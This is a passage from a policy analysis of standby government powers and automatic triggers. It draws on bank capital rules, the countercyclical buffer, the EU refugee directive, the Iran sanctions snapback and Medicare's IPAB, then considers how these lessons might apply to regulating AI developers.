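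Owners behaved much as the theory predicts. Of the 285 mines, 213 closed at least once, and the owners of 86 of these blamed the gold price. Most of the others had run out of ore, or their owners gave no reason. Gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. When the price recovered, few reopened. With other factors at their averages, a mine that was open one year had a 91.5 per cent chance of being open the next, compared with 16 per cent for a closed one. Owners of open mines were also slightly more willing to wait before closing them when the gold price was volatile. A company that only compared expected revenue with costs would have ignored volatility.

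However, the theory left out the rest of the company. By Moel and Tufano's estimate, an open mine had a 37 per cent chance of staying open if it was its owner's only mine, but 65 per cent if the owner had several. Companies were also slower to close a mine when their other mines were cheap to run. Other mines in the same state or province had no more influence than distant ones, which suggests that shared equipment was not the reason. Moel and Tufano suspect the cause is how companies divide money internally. The number of owners and the distance to headquarters made no measurable difference.

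Gold mining offers close to the best conditions for using an option well, because the price of gold is public and the owner who decides also bears the loss from a bad decision. Even so, companies with profits elsewhere seem to keep unprofitable mines open longer. Bank regulators have a weaker incentive to act, since they don't lose their own money when a bank fails.

### Bank rules that required action

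Until 1991, US regulators could largely choose how to deal with a troubled bank. That year GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have been more forceful in 37 of them. In these cases, regulators had left known problems uncorrected, or the bank had a history of breaking rules or ignoring earlier orders. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress passed a law that took away some of the regulators' discretion. According to the Cleveland Federal Reserve's Economic Commentary (1992), the law forced them to intervene earlier and to close failing banks promptly.

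The law's main trigger is capital, which is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners after it paid its debts. A bank with $100 of assets and $92 of debts has $8 of capital, so it can lose $8 before its depositors, or the public fund that insures them, lose anything. Regulators put each bank into one of five categories. Under the ratios in force in 2011, a bank was undercapitalised if its total capital fell below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or if it failed either of two other tests. It then had to produce a plan to raise more capital. If its tangible equity, the most solid kind of capital, fell to 2 per cent of total assets, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

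The rule had its first severe test in the financial crisis. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell below a threshold between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold first. If we count only whether a bank crossed a threshold before it failed, the trigger worked in 92 per cent of failures, far better than the 48 per cent assumed for a reluctant government in the opening worked example.

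Yet all 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of a bank's assets, hardly better than the 29.1 per cent for banks that had never crossed a threshold. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Closing a bank while its equity is still 2 per cent of its assets should in theory cost the fund nothing. For such a bank, a loss of 27.7 per cent implies that its assets brought in about 30 per cent less than its books showed, after the costs of closing it.

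The trigger came late because a bank may not record a loss until well after its loans have gone bad. In early 2008, bad loans already made up 4.5 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.25 per cent at similar healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Of the 270 banks, 40 per cent were already in one of the two worst categories when regulators first applied the rule. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters.

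Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble long before it failed. Of 252 failed banks, more than four fifths had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. But regulators often did little about it. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28 per cent received no other enforcement action until their last 90 days. That share fell to about 8 per cent for later failures, so regulators did learn from the crisis.

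Bank regulators with discretion were good at detecting danger but less willing to act on it. Congress fixed this by requiring them to act, but it tied the requirement to a measure that detected danger late. The worked example assumed that the government would act in time, so its 92 per cent figure greatly overstates how well this rule worked.

A rule based on bad loans would give more warning but also more false triggers. GAO built a statistical model from several early signs. In early 2008 it gave banks that later failed without crossing a capital threshold a 20 per cent chance of failing within a year, compared with 3 per cent for healthy banks. Regulators could reasonably limit the growth or dividends of a bank with a 20 per cent risk, but closing it would make no sense, because four in five such banks would survive the year.

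GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for such triggers. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, costing the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. A few months earlier, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a main capital ratio of 12 per cent, above the average for its size. But it was vulnerable because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and many of its deposits were uninsured and likely to be withdrawn quickly.

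Bank regulators again had information about the problems but were slow to act on it. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Federal Reserve had 17 unresolved concerns about Silicon Valley Bank at the end of 2019. The Fed began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. Signature Bank's regulator issued an enforcement action the day before that bank closed.

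Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the fund, object that the next crisis may have different warning signs from the last. They have a point, since a trigger based on the property loans that ruined banks in 2008 would have missed Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. Using several triggers with mild consequences may address this problem, but by February 2026 Congress had not acted on GAO's advice to adopt such triggers. The Federal Reserve was still reviewing its own procedures that August, according to GAO.

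The capital rule has benefits that figures on failed banks do not measure. Banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Officials told GAO that the rule also helps state regulators close a bank when they are under pressure to give it more time. Such pressure appears to be real, since Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues found that US banks were less likely to face formal enforcement between 2000 and 2015 if a politician from their home state chaired a congressional committee on banking.

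### A buffer that authorities released quickly

The countercyclical capital buffer is also a rule on bank capital, but it is one the authority can relax in an emergency. *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, a page from the Bank for International Settlements, traces it to the international standards published in December 2010 by the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors. A national authority makes banks hold more capital as risks build up and lowers the requirement when trouble comes, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

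Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and other assets, weighted by risk, and must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of them plus a 1 per cent buffer, or $11 billion in total. If the authority sets the buffer to zero, the same $11 billion can support $110 billion of assets, so the bank can lend $10 billion more or absorb $1 billion of losses without shrinking.

By 2020 the number of countries with a countercyclical capital buffer above zero had grown considerably, and many released theirs during the pandemic (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, *The countercyclical capital buffer*, 2020). Most jurisdictions with a positive buffer in 2019 reduced it, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020). The cuts took effect in the first half of 2020. They often helped foreign banks too, because countries apply one another's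 buffers to cross-border loans (Bank Underground, *With a little help from my friends*, 2020).

Nothing forced the authorities to act, but they acted within weeks. A power is much easier to use when the industry it applies to welcomes the change, and here banks and borrowers both wanted the requirement lowered. Everyone could also see the emergency.

Building up the capital, which banks have to do years earlier, is the unpopular part and corresponds to the option premium. An authority that had left its buffer at zero had nothing to release in 2020. The original design made this more likely because it linked the buffer mainly to lending booms, and the pandemic was unrelated to one. Some authorities have since decided to keep a positive buffer even in normal times, as the Basel Committee noted in 2022 (BIS). Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes a range of practices report* says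 that a growing number had done so by November 2024.

It is less certain that the releases achieved much. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that authorities had rarely cut a buffer before 2020, so there was little evidence of the effects. Hong Kong had done so only in late 2019, from 2.5 to 2 per cent. In 2020 governments were also supporting banks and businesses in many other ways, so the effect of the releases is hard to isolate.

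### Refugees and an undefined trigger

The EU's Temporary Protection Directive, adopted in July 2001, lets governments give everyone fleeing a particular crisis the right to stay, work and receive medical care without examining each case. It can be used only in a "mass influx", for which it sets no number. The European Commission has to propose using the directive. ICMPD's *The war in Ukraine and the renaissance of temporary protection* explains that at least 15 member states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, then have to agree.

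The EU did not use its 2001 directive on temporary protection for two decades. Calls to use it failed in 2011, after the Arab Spring, and in 2021, when people were fleeing the Taliban. They also failed in 2015, when nearly a million people, mostly Syrians, reached Greece (EU Migration Law Blog). Westlund and Chernenko consider the number of people displaced in 2015 comparable with the number from Ukraine in 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Ukrainian refugees EU could activate 2001 directive on immediate temporary protection*, governments and the Commission said in these earlier crises that the conditions were not met, and in 2015 they chose compulsory relocation instead. Nobody could disprove their claim about the conditions, because the directive does not specify how many people must be displaced.

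Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) put much of the blame on the voting rule. Most refugee crises put pressure on only a few member states. Those states could not use the power alone, and the others had little reason to vote for a measure that might bring more people to them.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed temporary protection on 2 March, and ministers adopted it unanimously two days later, although the EU had already declared the directive obsolete (Riisnæs). Several things had changed. The Commission expected four to seven million people. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa for 90 days, so without temporary protection they could still have come and would have had to file millions of separate asylum claims. EUAA's *Developments in Ukraine* describes the directive as meant to prevent that kind of overload. Many governments also wanted to show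 support for a neighbour under attack. We cannot tell from one activation which of these reasons mattered most.

The directive did nothing for the people who arrived in 2015, so it failed as a guarantee. It was still worth having, because ministers could act in two days using a text agreed 21 years earlier. A law that needs no standing staff costs little to keep. With a premium of 0.5 instead of 3 and no false triggers, the power in the worked example would be better than slow legislation if the government used it in more than one real emergency in 40.

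### Sanctions that returned by default

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but China or Russia could have vetoed any new resolution. The deal therefore allowed any party to report a significant breach, after which the Council had 30 days to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). Unless it adopted a resolution to do so, the old sanctions returned automatically.

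France, Germany and Britain reported to the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal (EEAS's *Iran* (2025)). On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia were in favour, nine members were against and two abstained, according to the United Nations record. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

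The effect of the default is unusually clear in this vote. A resolution of this kind needs nine votes and no veto. If the Council had voted instead on imposing sanctions, with every member holding the same views on the same evidence, the measure would have had the nine votes it needed. But China or Russia could have vetoed it alone, which would have produced the opposite result.

The default took effect only after somebody complained, however, and the three European governments were slow to do so. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits on enriched uranium since 2019. The Europeans acted when the mechanism was about to expire in October 2025, as Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) reports. Adner and Levinthal argued that companies need an outside deadline before they will abandon a failing project. The expiry date seems to have had a similar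 effect here, because the Europeans would have lost the power if they had waited another few months.

Britain, France and Germany had reasons to wait before restoring UN sanctions on Iran, because the threat gave them leverage only until they carried it out. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its stockpile of highly enriched uranium (Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). They said Iran did not engage seriously. Iran disagreed, and responded to the sanctions by moving to suspend its latest agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, which made its nuclear program harder to monitor.

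### A power that Congress repealed before its first use

Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to slow the growth of Medicare spending per person (Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017)). If spending rose faster than a target, the board would propose cuts, which would take effect unless Congress blocked them. Blocking them would have taken a supermajority (Eli's Hospice Insider's *Legislation*). Leaving the board's 15 seats empty would not have disabled the power, because the health secretary would then have had to write the proposal.

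Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board never had any members. Medicare spending grew fairly slowly in the years after 2010, according to the guide *Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*, so the empty seats did not cause a trigger to be missed. Congress abolished the board in a budget law that President Trump signed on 9 February 2018.

The board had almost no support from people who earn their living from health care, according to AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018). ASA (2018), the professional body for anaesthesiologists, complained of "sweeping powers" held by unelected appointees. It also objected that doctors would have borne a disproportionate share of the cuts, because hospitals and some other providers were exempt until 2020. Lopez and Sandefur (2018), in *Kudos to Congress for Repealing IPAB!*, objected on principle that the board could make law without a vote of Congress.

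That objection is serious, because a default of this kind does move decisions away from elected politicians. But it does not explain why the opposition was so much better organised than the support. If the board had cut payments by $3 billion a year, 150 million taxpayers would have saved $20 each, which few would write to Congress about, while a million doctors would have lost $3,000 each.

A standby power is also easiest to repeal while it is dormant. When Congress abolished the Independent Payment Advisory Board in 2018, Medicare spending was under control, so repeal caused no visible harm and few voters can have noticed the loss. Doctors, however, had known since 2010 that the board might cut their Medicare payments.

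### Strong defaults and the risk of repeal

A default that favours action makes a government more likely to use a power, but it also gives those who would lose from its use a stronger reason to get the power removed first. In the worked example, a discretionary power with 80 per cent detection and 60 per cent willingness to act had an expected cost of 23.0. If a default made the government act on every warning but doubled the chance of a false trigger from 10 to 20 per cent, the expected cost would fall to 18.2.

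Now let r be the probability that legislators repeal the default version before it is needed, which leaves the cost of 31 for a power that nobody uses. The expected cost becomes

(1 − r) × 18.2 + r × 31 = 18.2 + 12.8r

The default is still the better choice if r is below about 38 per cent. This assumes that the discretionary power is safe from repeal, which is probably nearly true of a power that nobody expects to be used. It also assumes that the trigger works in time. If it is as late as the banks' capital ratios were, a default only guarantees that the government will act late.

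The snapback survived for ten years partly because Britain, France or the United States could veto the new Security Council resolution needed to repeal it, whereas Congress could abolish the Medicare board with an ordinary budget law. Legislators usually can't stop their successors from repealing a domestic power, but they can give them less reason to do so. They might spread the losses more evenly than the Medicare board's exemptions allowed, or limit the default to a short, mild measure that needs approval to continue.

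An early default response with small consequences also handles uncertainty better. The Medicare board and the bank rules each relied on one main measure. Bank regulators could have combined an automatic but light response to bad loans with the existing duty to close a bank that has almost no capital left. A false trigger would then have slowed a bank's growth somewhat, and regulators would have had practice in acting before they had to close a bank.

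### How far these cases apply to AI

Capital and public spending are much easier to measure than an AI model's capabilities. Banks report their accounts every quarter under common rules, and thousands of banks have provided decades of evidence about which signs precede failure. GAO could test its warning model on 295 failures. AI regulators have no comparable record of disasters and would not want to wait for one. They should therefore expect their triggers to be less reliable than the capital-ratio trigger for banks, which itself came too late.

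The leading AI developers also resemble the largest banks more than the small ones that made up most of the failures. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that a large bank short of capital is more likely than a small one to receive financial help or extra time. A government may similarly hesitate to halt a company that its armed forces and much of its economy rely on, and that has far more influence than the owners of a small bank.

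The quick releases of 2020 are weak evidence of whether officials would restrict AI, because lowering a capital buffer benefited banks. Restricting a model would impose a large loss on one company, as the Medicare cuts would have on doctors. That company would also have the money and the motive to lobby against the power before anyone used it. But the US government showed in June 2026 that it can be willing to impose such a loss, at least on a company it was already in dispute with.

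The refugees of 2022 were visible to everyone within days, but a dangerous AI model might sit on a company's servers for months without any public sign. Governments that disagree about the evidence will find it easier to say that the conditions are not met. However, harm from AI could affect many countries at once, which would remove the split between front-line states and the rest that blocked the directive in 2015.

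A snapback for AI would be harder to enforce than the one for Iran. The governments that restored those sanctions had much larger economies than Iran's, and inspectors had spent years measuring Iran's uranium. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China. A default like the snapback could stop either country from vetoing a finding against itself, but other countries would have little power to make it comply. Iran's reaction also suggests that a state could expel AI inspectors and continue training while other countries could no longer monitor its data centres.
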